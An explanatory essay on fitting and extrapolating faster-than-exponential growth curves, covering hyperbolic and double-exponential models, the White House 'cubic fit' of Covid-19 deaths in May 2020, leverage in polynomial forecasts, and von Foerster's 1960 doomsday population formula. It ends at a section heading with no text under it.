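# Extrapolating Faster-than-Exponential Growth in Computing and the Economy

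## Exponential, hyperbolic and double-exponential growth

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. World population grew this way for most of recorded history. World output has also grown this way over thousands of years, and some records of computing power and AI capability look similar. Forecasters have repeatedly fitted a curve to one of these records and extended it, sometimes to enormous values and sometimes to infinity on a specific date. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

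David Roodman argued in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that good models of the past can predict an impossible future. This puzzle is partly about evidence, but much of it comes from how a few families of curves behave mathematically.

### Logarithms and log plots

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, however low. The balance of a savings account that earns 1% a year grows exponentially. The everyday use of the word to mean "very fast" is misleading here, because the curves that matter below eventually overtake every exponential, even if they start out slower.

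The logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise a base to get that number. With base 10, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. With base 2, the logarithm counts doublings, so the logarithm of 8 is also 3. Mathematicians mostly use the natural logarithm, written ln, whose base is about 2.718, because the slope of ln Y over time is exactly the growth rate of the quantity Y. Changing the base only changes the units. In any base, logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so if a quantity is multiplied by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year.

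On a log scale, equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose steepness is the growth rate, and if the line bends upwards, the growth rate is rising. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, began by plotting population estimates from year 0 onwards this way, and the curve bent strongly upwards until about 1970.

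People often misread log plots. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the same curve of Covid-19 deaths on either a log or an ordinary scale, and asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more. About 84% of those who saw the ordinary scale answered correctly, against 41% of those who saw the log scale. The likely reason is that steepness on a log plot shows percentage growth rather than the number of deaths, so the steeper period can easily be the one with fewer deaths.

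The doubling time expresses the growth rate in a form that is easier to grasp. For exponential growth it is constant, and equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the rate, or roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. A quantity growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years.

### Fitting a curve by least squares

Analysts usually fit a curve to scattered data by choosing a formula with a few adjustable numbers and then setting those numbers by least squares. This means choosing the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the observations and the curve, as described in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

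Suppose three yearly readings are 100, 200 and 800. Counted in doublings above 100, they are 0, 1 and 3. The least-squares line through these logarithms rises 1.5 doublings a year. It runs a sixth of a doubling below the first and last readings and a third of a doubling above the middle one, which is the pattern a straight line leaves when fitted to an upward-bending curve. Extended by a year, the line gives about 2,000. But the readings doubled and then quadrupled, and if the next increase is eightfold, the fourth reading will be 6,400. The same three readings support forecasts that differ by about a factor of three, and least squares alone doesn't rule out either.

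Curve fitting finds the best member of a family of curves, but the analyst has to supply the family, which is the method's main limit. Statisticians compare families with information criteria, scores that reward close fit and penalise extra parameters. The analyst also chooses whether to fit the data or their logarithms, which matters a lot for a record that spans many powers of ten. In a fit to the raw numbers, a 10% miss on the largest value outweighs the errors on all earlier values, while in a fit to the logarithms a 10% miss counts the same anywhere. NIST says extrapolations are "sometimes necessary, but require caution".

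### The growth equation

One equation covers both exponential growth and the curves that reach infinity:

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B)

Here Y is the size of whatever is growing, dY/dt is how much it gains per unit of time, and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, s·Y^B. The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. If B is 0.5, doubling the size raises the growth rate by about 41%, and if B is 0, size doesn't affect the growth rate.

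*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) recounts an argument from the 1960 article for why size should affect the growth rate. If two populations each grow at rate s, the combined population also grows at rate s, so exponential growth needs no interaction among the members. A positive B means that the members affect one another and that the net effect is helpful, as when people copy each other's inventions.

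With B = 0 the solution is the familiar one, Y = Y₀·e^(st), where Y₀ is the size today. With B above zero, move everything involving Y to one side and integrate:

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − sBt

The left side is one over Y^B. The right side falls in a straight line as time passes, so it must hit zero at some point, and when one over Y^B is zero, Y is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and the moment when it happens is the singularity date. Setting the right side to zero and writing g for today's growth rate, the wait comes out as

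time to the singularity = 1/(B·g)

So B and today's growth rate together determine the date of the singularity. At 3% growth, the singularity is 33.3 years away if B = 1 and 67 years away if B = 0.5. If B = 0.01, a dependence on size too weak to measure, it is about 3,300 years away, which is still finite. In this equation, growth avoids a singularity only if B is zero or negative. Johansen and Sornette make the same point in general terms, noting that any positive exponent, however small, leads to a singularity.

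The doubling time shrinks as the singularity approaches. Solving the equation for Y shows that size depends only on the time left before the singularity, and that Y doubles when the time left shrinks to 2^(−B) of what it was. Each doubling therefore takes a fixed fraction, 1 − 2^(−B), of the time left when it starts. The fraction is one half for B = 1 and about 29% for B = 0.5. A hyperbola with B = 1 and 33.3 years to go doubles in 16.7 years, then in 8.3, then in 4.2. An infinite number of doublings fits inside the 33.3 years because a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one.

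Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, gives an example of such a hyperbola, with its singularity in about 2078. Its doubling time falls from 540 years in the year 1000 to 490 a century later and 40 by 2000. Nielsen concludes that people should quote doubling times only for exponential growth, since any other doubling time is out of date as soon as they calculate it. This is a good reason not to project with a single doubling time. But comparing how doubling times change is also the quickest way to tell the curves apart, so they seem worth keeping.

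Nielsen's other point is about appearances. On an ordinary plot a hyperbola looks like a long stagnation followed by an explosion, and readers go hunting for the event that set it off. Plot one over Y instead, and a hyperbola with B = 1 turns into a straight falling line with no take-off anywhere on it. (The plot has a weakness of its own. It squeezes all the large recent values into a sliver just above zero, where a twofold error is hard to see.)

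### The double exponential, and why it never arrives

Hyperbolas are not the only curves that outrun every exponential. In double-exponential growth the logarithm itself rises exponentially:

ln Y = a + b·e^(ct)

with b and c positive. The growth rate is then b·c·e^(ct), which itself grows at the constant rate c. It passes 10%, 100% and 1,000% a year in due course, yet on any date one cares to name it is still a finite number, and so is Y.

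The double exponential differs most clearly from the hyperbola in how its growth rate depends on size. Its growth rate is c·(ln Y − a), so each tenfold increase in Y adds the same number of percentage points to the rate, whereas for a hyperbola with B = 1 it multiplies the rate by ten.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper about AI systems that help to build their successors, gives a general test for which kind of curve one is dealing with. Suppose the speed of growth depends on size in some way, dY/dt = f(Y), with f always positive. The time needed to climb a small step dY is the step divided by the speed, dY/f(Y). Add up those times from today's size all the way to infinity:

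t* = ∫ dY/f(Y), from Y₀ to ∞

The curve reaches infinity at t* if and only if the total time is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Superexponential growth is a separate condition, which requires the growth rate f(Y)/Y to eventually exceed every fixed level.

If dY/dt = Y·ln Y and Y starts above 1, the growth rate is ln Y, which rises without limit as Y does, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. Substituting u = ln Y turns the blow-up integral of dY/(Y·ln Y) into the integral of du/u, which is ln u. Since ln u also grows without limit, Y doesn't reach infinity in finite time, and there is no singularity. The solution is ln Y = (ln Y₀)·e^t, a double exponential.

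Counting doublings gives the same result with less calculus. Under Y·ln Y, the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings so far, so successive doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... The sum of this series grows without limit, though very slowly. For a hyperbola with B = 1, the doubling times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and the sum converges to 2. The doubling time shrinks towards zero in both cases, but only the hyperbola's shrinks fast enough to fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time.

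Roodman repeats the economist Robert Solow's joke about this distinction, that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

Equations of this kind leave little room between exponentials and hyperbolas. Ord shows that squaring the logarithm, to give Y·(ln Y)², is enough to bring the singularity back. To show how Y·ln Y could arise, he imagines a population of AI researchers in which each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many there are, because each benefits a little from the others' work. The total then grows as Y·ln Y. Double exponentials also appear in economics, where Roodman points out that they are the solutions to Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology. Ord argues that the gap between exponentials and hyperbolas becomes much wider once one allows for the time each round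 of improvement takes.

Superexponential growth can be milder than hyperbolic growth. Ord notes that if something grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow e^(0.05t²), whose logarithm is only quadratic. A rising growth rate makes growth superexponential, but it is not enough to produce a singularity.

### Three curves from one starting point

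The difference between these families is tiny in the short run, though it eventually becomes large. Suppose a quantity of size 1 is growing at 3% a year, about the present pace of the world economy. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projects growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

The hyperbola with B = 1, Y = 1/(1 − 0.03t), has a growth rate of 3% at t = 0, rising by 0.09 percentage points a year. The double exponential ln Y = −1 + e^(0.03t) starts with the same size, growth rate and acceleration. The plain exponential Y = e^(0.03t) starts with the same size and growth rate, but its growth rate is constant.

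| Years from now | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| −30 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 40 | 3.32 | 10.2 | no value |

After ten years, the hyperbola and the double exponential differ by less than 1%. After thirty years, the hyperbola has grown tenfold, while the double exponential has grown 4.3-fold. The hyperbola becomes infinite after 33.3 years, when the double exponential has grown about 5.6-fold and is growing at a little over 8% a year.

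The double exponential still grows very fast. It reaches tenfold growth about a decade after the hyperbola does, and a century from now it stands at roughly 190 million times today's level. Replacing a hyperbola with a double exponential avoids infinity, but it adds less realism than it seems to.

### What a singularity date means

A hyperbola that fits past growth must stop fitting before its singularity, because no population, economy or computer will ever be infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat such singularities as mathematical idealisations that signal a coming change of regime. On this reading, something that the equation leaves out, and that was once small enough to ignore, must become important by the date of the singularity.

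One possible limit on hyperbolic growth is time. The growth equation assumes that every gain feeds back into further growth at once. Roodman says this may be a fair approximation when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. For a hyperbola with B = 1, the growth rate is one divided by the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so growth of 1% a year means that a hundred years remain, and growth of 1% an hour means that a hundred hours remain. The approximation would have failed for factories, schools and laboratories long before growth reached 1% an hour. Other possible limits Roodman suggests include the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

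The formula can still be useful before it breaks down. Exponential growth cannot go on forever either, but biologists still use it to model the early spread of bacteria in a dish. Ord argues similarly that if the ceiling is many powers of ten above the starting point, a hyperbola may fit across a very large range of sizes, even if it fits for only a short time.

In the worked example, suppose that growth fades to nothing as Y approaches 1,000 times today's level, so that the right side of the equation is multiplied by (1 − Y/1000). The new curve reaches tenfold growth only about four weeks later than the pure hyperbola. It passes 900-fold growth in year 33.6, slightly after the supposed singularity, and then levels off. A forecaster who trusted the pure hyperbola would have been wrong that Y would become infinite, but very nearly right about the first thirty years and the upheaval at the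 end of them. If the ceiling were instead five times today's level, the same forecaster would have been badly wrong. A forecaster can't work out where the ceiling is from the singularity date alone.

### Acceleration, the choice of curve, and the future

Arguments about these forecasts tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether past growth accelerated is usually the easiest question to answer. In the table, an exponential traced back thirty years is at 0.41, while both accelerating curves are above 0.5, a gap that even rough data should reveal. But a few years of data would reveal almost nothing about the acceleration, because it is 0.09 percentage points a year in the example, and the IMF expects world growth to change by more than four times that between 2026 and 2027. A bend on a log plot can also come from a single breakpoint, where growth switches from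 one exponential to a faster one. In that case growth has accelerated once, which is a much weaker claim than that it always accelerates.

It is far harder to determine which curve describes the acceleration. Over the past thirty years of the example, the hyperbola and the double exponential never differ by more than 5%. Choosing among hyperbolas is also difficult. When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit population, output and stock-market records directly, they found many solutions whose typical errors differed by a few percent at most, too little to prefer one over another. They instead fixed the singularity date in advance, and curves with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all fit the recent acceleration of population.

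Older data can, in principle, help distinguish the two curves. A hundred years back, the double exponential is at 0.39 and the hyperbola at 0.25. Further back, the double exponential flattens out near 0.37 while the hyperbola keeps falling towards zero. But estimates tend to be worst for the remote past, and a few distant, doubtful points can have great leverage, meaning that they pull the fitted curve strongly towards themselves.

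No fit, however good, can show whether the curve will continue. Ord's mathematical reason is that the blow-up integral runs over every size up to infinity, so whether it is finite depends on growth at sizes nobody has yet observed. A process can show increasing returns over the whole measured range and still never blow up. Extrapolating the curve therefore requires a reason to think that whatever tied the growth rate to size in the past will continue to do so. For population, on Roodman's account, the two were linked because new ideas about growing wheat or raising sheep ultimately fed more people, who could then have more ideas. That link stopped holding in most of the world in the last century or so, when richer people began having fewer children.

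## Cubic trends on a log scale and the White House forecast of May 2020

When data don't follow a straight line on a log scale, adding squared and cubed terms lets the trend bend. The resulting cubic trend, a + bt + ct² + dt³, requires no theory of what is growing, and a spreadsheet can fit it in seconds. In May 2020 the White House published such a curve for daily US deaths from Covid-19. It fell almost to zero by the middle of the month, when about 1,500 Americans a day were still dying of the disease. The same arithmetic can make a cubic trend for computing power or population rise to enormous values.

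### The chart and its purpose

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, posted the chart on Twitter on 5 May. It showed daily deaths alongside three successive forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. A red dotted curve labelled "cubic fit" ran through the data and past the last observation. The tweet, reproduced in Just the Social Facts' *What were they thinking?* (2020), described "a curve-fitting exercise to summarize COVID-19's observed trajectory" and added that IHME's curves had matched the data fairly well.

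The curve came from Kevin Hassett, an economist who had chaired the Council until 2019 and returned to the White House as an unpaid adviser. The Washington Post had already reported that the "cubic model" showed deaths essentially reaching zero by 15 May. Hassett told the Post, "I have never, ever said that that's my projection" (quoted in The National Memo, *Top Trump Adviser's Model Predicts Deaths at Zero by May 15*). He told the New York Times that he had used "just a canned function in Excel, a cubic polynomial" (Business Insider, *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'*, 2020). The Council's acting chair, Tomas Philipson, accused critics of confusing data smoothing with forecasting.

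Hassett gave the fullest account on 12 May, in a webinar transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Reopening the Coronavirus-Closed Economy Principles and Tradeoffs* (2020). Death reports dipped around weekends, so his team smoothed them and plotted the result against old and new IHME forecasts to see which the data followed. He said someone outside the team then got the chart and mischaracterized it to the Post.

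Smoothing the data was reasonable, but a curve meant only for smoothing doesn't need to continue past the last observation. This one did, beside three real forecasts and with no disclaimer on the chart, as Vice pointed out. It's also unclear how the White House used the curve. The Post reported that officials were relying on the cubic model, among others, in decisions about reopening the economy, but Larry Kudlow, who directed the National Economic Council, told CNN that "we didn't change anything based on that".

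The curve was misleading even as a summary of the past. Just the Social Facts read the three IHME forecasts for mid-May off the chart as about 500 deaths a day in the March version, 150 to 200 in the April version, and about 1,500 in the version of 4 May. The red curve ran close to the April version, which made the two older, more hopeful forecasts look right. Hassett said at Brookings that the early modelling had "really nailed it". Three days later, the Washington Post's count for 15 May was 1,491 deaths. The newest IHME forecast for that day was 1,551, about 4% higher.

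Weekly deaths kept falling at first, from 9,184 in the week ending 16 May to a low of 3,807 in the last full week of June, but were back up to 8,252 by the week ending 1 August. These figures come from the National Center for Health Statistics' *Daily Updates of Totals by Week and State* (2020), which counts by date of death. Ahmad, Cisewski and colleagues (2021), in *Provisional Mortality Data*, put the total for 2020 at 377,883, of which roughly 280,000 came after 16 May.

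Information available at the time was enough to reject a figure near zero. The economist Justin Wolfers told Vice that about 20,000 new cases were appearing each day and that people could die about two weeks after infection. Many of the people who would die in mid-May were therefore already infected, and the fitted curve did not use that information.

### Did the curve use logarithms?

Hassett's public descriptions mention a cubic polynomial but not logarithms, and the date at which the curve nears zero doesn't show whether he used them. In Mother Jones' *Lying With Statistics, COVID-19 Edition* (2020), Kevin Drum fitted an ordinary cubic to daily deaths up to 3 May, and it also reached zero in about two weeks.

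The tail is better evidence, because an ordinary cubic that is heading down crosses zero into negative deaths, whereas the published curve levelled off just above zero. The Correspondent collected some of the guesses about how the curve was made. The sociologist Kieran Healy suspected that someone had drawn the last few dots by hand. The biologist Carl Bergstrom first suggested a cubic spline, which joins several cubics end to end, and later the exponential of a quadratic.

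A cubic fitted to the logarithm of deaths produces the tail without any drawing by hand, because converting a logarithm back to a count always gives a positive number. On the day of the tweet, the statistician Cosma Shalizi published code for such a fit in *How Not to Fit a Trend* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2020). He used data from after 1 March, extended the curve to August, and called the method "blind, idiot curve-fitting", with or without the logarithm. The same day, *Comparing the CEA's "cubic model" to quadratic and quartic models* (dgrtwo, 2020), by the data scientist David Robinson, fitted polynomials of degree two, three and four to the logarithm of deaths plus one and projected each 20 days ahead.

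Just the Social Facts found that a cubic on log deaths came out very similar to the Council's curve. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, went further in StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020) and gave an equation for the red curve, crediting Lucy D'Agostino McGowan with duplicating it:

ln(deaths + 0.5) = −0.0000393t³ + 0.00804t² − 0.329t − 0.865

Here t is the day of the year, and the added half avoids taking the logarithm of zero on days without deaths. The original very probably used logarithms, though this inference is based on how well the reconstructions match it, not on any statement by Hassett or the Council.

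### Inside and outside the data

Over a short enough stretch, almost any smooth curve looks like a cubic. By Taylor's theorem, a smooth curve near a chosen date equals a cubic plus a remainder that shrinks with the fourth power of the distance from that date, so halving the stretch makes the remainder about a sixteenth as large. A close cubic fit is therefore weak evidence that the process follows a cubic, because many other processes would produce one too.

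The hyperbola from the previous section, with its singularity after 33.3 years, shows how this goes wrong. Its logarithm is −ln(1 − 0.03t). Writing u for 0.03t, the cubic that best matches this logarithm near today is u + u²/2 + u³/3. Exponentiating the cubic gives 2.34 after 20 years, where the hyperbola gives 2.50, and 4.7 after 30 years, where the hyperbola gives 10. At year 40 it gives 12, although the hyperbola has already passed its singularity. A cubic fitted on a log scale can never produce a singularity date, even when the data are hyperbolic.

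Far from the data, the sign of d alone determines whether the curve rises or falls, because when t grows tenfold, the squared term grows a hundredfold and the cubed term a thousandfold. On a log scale, a negative d means a rapid fall towards zero in the future and superexponential growth as the curve is extended into the past, and a positive d means the reverse. The equation for the red curve, extended backwards, gives about 33 million deaths on 1 December 2019. Lumley observes that the fitting procedure takes no account of the direction of time, so the forward extension deserves hardly more trust than the backward one.

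Converting from logarithms back to counts then magnifies any error. On a base-10 scale, an error of 0.3 doubles or halves the answer and an error of 1 changes it tenfold. For 15 May, when t is 136, the four terms of the equation are

−98.9 + 148.7 − 44.7 − 0.9 = 4.2

and e^4.2 is roughly 70 deaths. The forecast is a small remainder left after much larger numbers cancel. If the cubic coefficient were 1% larger or smaller and the others stayed the same, the forecast would be 26 or 187. The true count of 1,491 was about 21 times the forecast.

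Choosing the degree more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Just the Social Facts added a fourth power to the log fit and found it significant, with a coefficient 5.9 times its standard error, while a fifth power was not. The quartic followed the data better and fell more slowly from the peak, closer to IHME's newest forecast. But its projection to 15 May also failed, and the post gives this as the reason not to predict with polynomials. Other polynomial forecasts were also very wrong. According to Fund's *Predicting the course of COVID with a "cubic model"*, the Israeli professor Isaac Ben-Israel used a polynomial of degree six to support a claim that cases would reach zero in May. An Indian news channel claimed forecasting accuracy of over 94% for a quadratic and 98% for a cubic.

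Critics also brought up Hassett's 1999 book, which predicted that the Dow Jones index would soon reach 36,000. Lumley thought the comparison unfair, because the book at least had a theory of how investors price shares, while the cubic had none. The book's forecast failed because its theory was wrong.

### Leverage in a seven-point example

Leverage measures how strongly an observation affects the fitted curve. It is the amount the curve rises at that point if the observation is raised by one unit and the curve is refitted. An observation with leverage 0 has no effect on the curve, and one with leverage 1 forces the curve to pass through it. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so a cubic, which has four, has an average leverage of 4/7 when fitted to seven points.

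Take seven observations of log₁₀ Y, at x = −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and suppose a forecaster wants the value at x = 6. One unit of log₁₀ Y is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. The calculation is easiest if one builds the cubic from four patterns instead of from the raw powers of x:

| Pattern | Values at x = −3 to 3 | Sum of squares | Value at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 1 |
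| x | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 28 | 6 |
| x² − 4 | 5, 0, −3, −4, −3, 0, 5 | 84 | 32 |
| (x³ − 7x)/6 | −1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 1 | 6 | 29 |

If any two of these rows are multiplied together entry by entry, the products sum to zero. Statisticians call such patterns orthogonal, and least squares can fit each of them separately. If the observation at x = −3 rises by one unit, each pattern's coefficient changes by the pattern's value at −3 divided by the sum of its squared values. The curve's change at any other point is the sum of these coefficient changes, each multiplied by its pattern's value at that point.

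At x = −3, the contributions are 1/7, 9/28, 25/84 and 1/6. The first two add up to 13/28, the leverage in a straight-line fit. Adding the third gives 16/21 for a quadratic, and all four give 13/14 for a cubic, so any change in the first observation changes the cubic's fitted value at that point by 13/14 as much.

At x = 6 the contributions are 1/7, −18/28, 160/84 and −29/6, or +0.14, −0.64, +1.90 and −4.83. Their running totals are the changes in the forecast:

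| Trend | Leverage of first point | Change in forecast at x = 6 | Effect on Y | Standard error at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.46 | −0.5 orders | divided by 3.2 | 1.2σ |
| Quadratic | 0.76 | +1.4 orders | multiplied by 25 | 3.7σ |
| Cubic | 0.93 | −3.4 orders | divided by 2,700 | 12.4σ |

If the oldest recorded value is ten times too high, a linear fit will forecast too low, a quadratic too high, and a cubic far too low. The direction of the error depends on the polynomial's degree, which forecasters usually choose for convenience.

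The last column assumes that every observation has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. (Correlated errors, which persist from one observation to the next, generally make matters worse.) The variance of the cubic forecast is then σ² times

1/7 + 6²/28 + 32²/84 + 29²/6 = 153.8

whose square root is 12.4. If the observations are typically off by 0.1 orders, about 26%, the forecast has a standard error of 1.24 orders, a factor of 17. Nearly all of that comes from the cubic pattern.

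The reliability of a cubic extrapolation depends heavily on how far it reaches compared with the length of the record. In the example, the forecaster extends a span of six steps by three more. *Use of all cause mortality to quantify the consequences of covid-19*, a study of the Italian town of Nembro, also extrapolated a cubic, but it used eight years of monthly population counts to project a little over three months ahead, and it averaged the result with a second projection. The resulting estimate of 11,525 residents, compared with 11,505 at the start of the year, is unlikely to have been far off.

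The Council's curve falls between these cases. For a cubic fit to a daily series from 26 February, when Robinson's data begin, to 4 May, the same arithmetic gives the first day a leverage of 0.21, nearly four times the average. There were hardly any deaths in February, but doubling the count for that one day lowers the forecast for 15 May by 15%. Doubling the count for the last day raises it by 46%. 3 May was a Sunday, and Just the Social Facts notes that the count for 4 May was low too, so the record ended in one of its regular dips.

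But noise can't account for the whole failure. With 69 daily counts, the cubic's standard error for 15 May is only about 1.3σ. The actual miss would lie within two standard errors only if daily counts typically scattered around the curve by a factor of about three, which is more than the weekend dips. The larger fault was assuming that log deaths followed a cubic.

### A remote early point

Long records often begin with a few isolated values, such as those for mechanical calculators in a computing series or guesses at ancient populations. Adding an eighth observation at x = −9 shows how one such value affects a cubic.

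At x = −9 the four patterns take the values 1, −9, 77 and −111. Squaring each, dividing by its sum of squares and adding up gives

1/7 + 81/28 + 5,929/84 + 12,321/6 = 2,127.1

The old seven-point cubic has a variance of 2,127.1σ² when extended back to −9, so the seven points barely constrain the curve there. When the new observation joins the fit, its leverage is 2,127.1/(1 + 2,127.1), or about 0.9995, and the curve passes almost exactly through it.

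Analysts look for bad data by checking the residual, the gap between an observation and the curve, but the residual at the remote point is then useless for this. It equals the distance between the observation and the old cubic, divided by 2,128. If the remote value is ten times too high, its residual changes by about a tenth of a percent.

The remote point nonetheless appears to improve the forecast. Multiplying the patterns' values at x = 6 by those at x = −9, and dividing by the sums of squares as before, gives −509.0, which measures how strongly the two ends of the cubic move together. The new variance at x = 6 is

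153.8 − 509.0²/2,128.1 = 32.1

so the standard error falls from 12.4σ to 5.7σ. The gain is real if a single cubic governs the whole span from −9 to 6. The formula takes that for granted, and neither the small residual nor the smaller standard error offers any support for it.

Suppose instead that the quantity was constant until a breakpoint at x = −3 and has grown tenfold per step since. Then log₁₀ Y is −3 at x = −9, and −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 at the seven points from x = −3 to x = 3. These seven points lie exactly on a line, and a cubic fitted to them alone forecasts 6 at x = 6. At x = −9 the line gives −9, six orders of magnitude below the observed value. Each order of that gap shifts the forecast by −509.0/2,128.1, or −0.24, so the eight-point cubic forecasts 4.57 instead of 6. If growth continues at its present rate, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 27.

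The fit still looks excellent. The data span a factor of a million, and the curve comes within 1% of the remote point and within 17% of all the others. The standard error calculated from these residuals is 0.37 orders of magnitude, but the forecast is off by 1.43.

### Deletion tests and other remedies

The simplest check is to delete the earliest observations one at a time, refitting after each deletion, and see how much the forecast changes. In the breakpoint example, removing the remote point moves the forecast from 4.57 back to 6, a change that nothing in the residuals indicated. Drum did something similar with the Covid data and found that the fitted curves were very sensitive to the starting date.

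Deleting a point can move the forecast even when the data are good, though, because it leaves fewer observations to fit. In the seven-point example, removing the first observation raises the standard error of the cubic forecast from 12.4σ to 17.8σ, so some movement is expected. Deleting points one at a time can also miss an error that several points share, for instance because they come from the same historian. In that case it makes sense to remove those points as a group.

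A gentler alternative to deleting an observation is to weight each one by one over the variance of its error, so that doubtful values count for less. This has little effect on the leverage of a remote point in a cubic fit. If the observation at x = −9 has errors ten times as large as the others, it gets a hundredth of their weight, but its leverage only drops from 0.9995 to 0.955 because no other observations are nearby to hold the curve in place.

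Weighting the points also lets an analyst choose the answer, even when fitting a straight line. In *When trying to fit an exponential curve, don't weight all the points*, an online exchange about the price-performance of graphics chips, the analysts said they had fitted a line to logarithms but weighted each point by the square root of its value. This favoured the larger, mostly recent values. They did this because the unweighted data didn't look straight on a log scale. A commenter replied that the unweighted version looked more like a good exponential fit. It seems better to set weights from what is known about measurement error, before seeing which trend they produce.

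Orthogonal polynomials, like the four patterns above, reduce rounding error. Over a short range of dates far from zero, t, t² and t³ are almost perfectly correlated, so a computer can lose accuracy when estimating their separate coefficients. Orthogonal polynomials avoid this problem and show how much each degree contributes to a forecast. But they describe the same cubic and give the same forecast. Shalizi and Robinson both used R's poly function, which builds orthogonal polynomials by default, but this did not make the extrapolation safer.

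Splines do change the extrapolation. As *Visualizing trends* explains, a spline is a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at dates called knots. Because the early pieces can bend separately, distant data affect the recent end of the curve less. A "natural" spline is also straight beyond its outermost knots, so no cubed term can dominate the forecast.

The straight tail still depends on the slope at the end of the data, which is hard to estimate. Continuing the red curve in a straight line on the log scale from 4 May would have given roughly 165 deaths on 15 May. This is better than 70 but still only a ninth of the true figure, because the cubic was already falling too steeply when the data ended. Using a straight tail also means assuming that the growth rate will stop rising, which is a problem for questions about accelerating growth.

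A backtest, which fits the curve to early data only and compares its forecast with what came next, comes closest to testing how well a curve forecasts. Bowdoin College's *Multivariable calculus* course has students fit polynomials of various degrees to Covid deaths and compare the errors on the fitted days with the errors on the days that follow. The comparison should include a very simple rule, such as assuming that weekly deaths will stay the same. Applied to the 13,169 deaths in the week ending 2 May, that rule would have given a forecast 43% too high for the week ending 16 May. The equation for the red curve gives about 1,000 deaths for that week, a ninth of the actual number.

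Robinson's script of 8 May, in dgrtwo's *Showing how a 3rd-degree polynomial model would predict future deaths* (2020), shows how the forecast would change if the plateau in deaths continued. It repeats the latest week of data into the future and refits the cubic with each added day.

Backtests also have limits. Forecasts made on neighbouring dates share most of their data, so twenty of them amount to far fewer than twenty independent trials. An analyst who tries many curves and keeps the one with the best score has in effect fitted the curve to the test. A backtest can also cover only changes that have already happened. Hassett himself explained at Brookings that while deaths are still rising, a flexible curve will project a further rise because the data do not bend yet.

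## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

Unlike the White House cubic, the best-known hyperbolic forecast had a theory behind it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday* in *Science* that November. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", and they put the date in the title.

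### The theory and the fit

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that a species able to communicate can avoid this slowdown. In their account, its members form coalitions until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature, and larger coalitions play better. The growth rate then rises with population, which corresponds to a positive exponent B in the growth equation.

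They collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to be copied from another. Least squares gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The power 0.99 is 1/B, so B is about 1.01, a much stronger dependence on size than the weak one they had tentatively assumed. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

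The stated error was ±0.009 on the power and ±5.5 years on the date, so 2022 and 2031 were also within the range for the singularity. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in an interview in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

According to the article, Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The article described its own position as much better, because it was extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation. The 4% figure holds for years but not for doublings, since the formula's population doubles about five times between year 0 and 1960 and infinitely often in the 66 years after that.

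How seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the forecast is debatable. They also ran the formula backwards, for fun, and found that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the 1960 article was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster never expected the doomsday to arrive. The 1960 article's last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to halve the birth rate and hold families to just above two children. The forecast was therefore conditional on growth continuing as before, and we can test whether it did.

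### The forecast against the record

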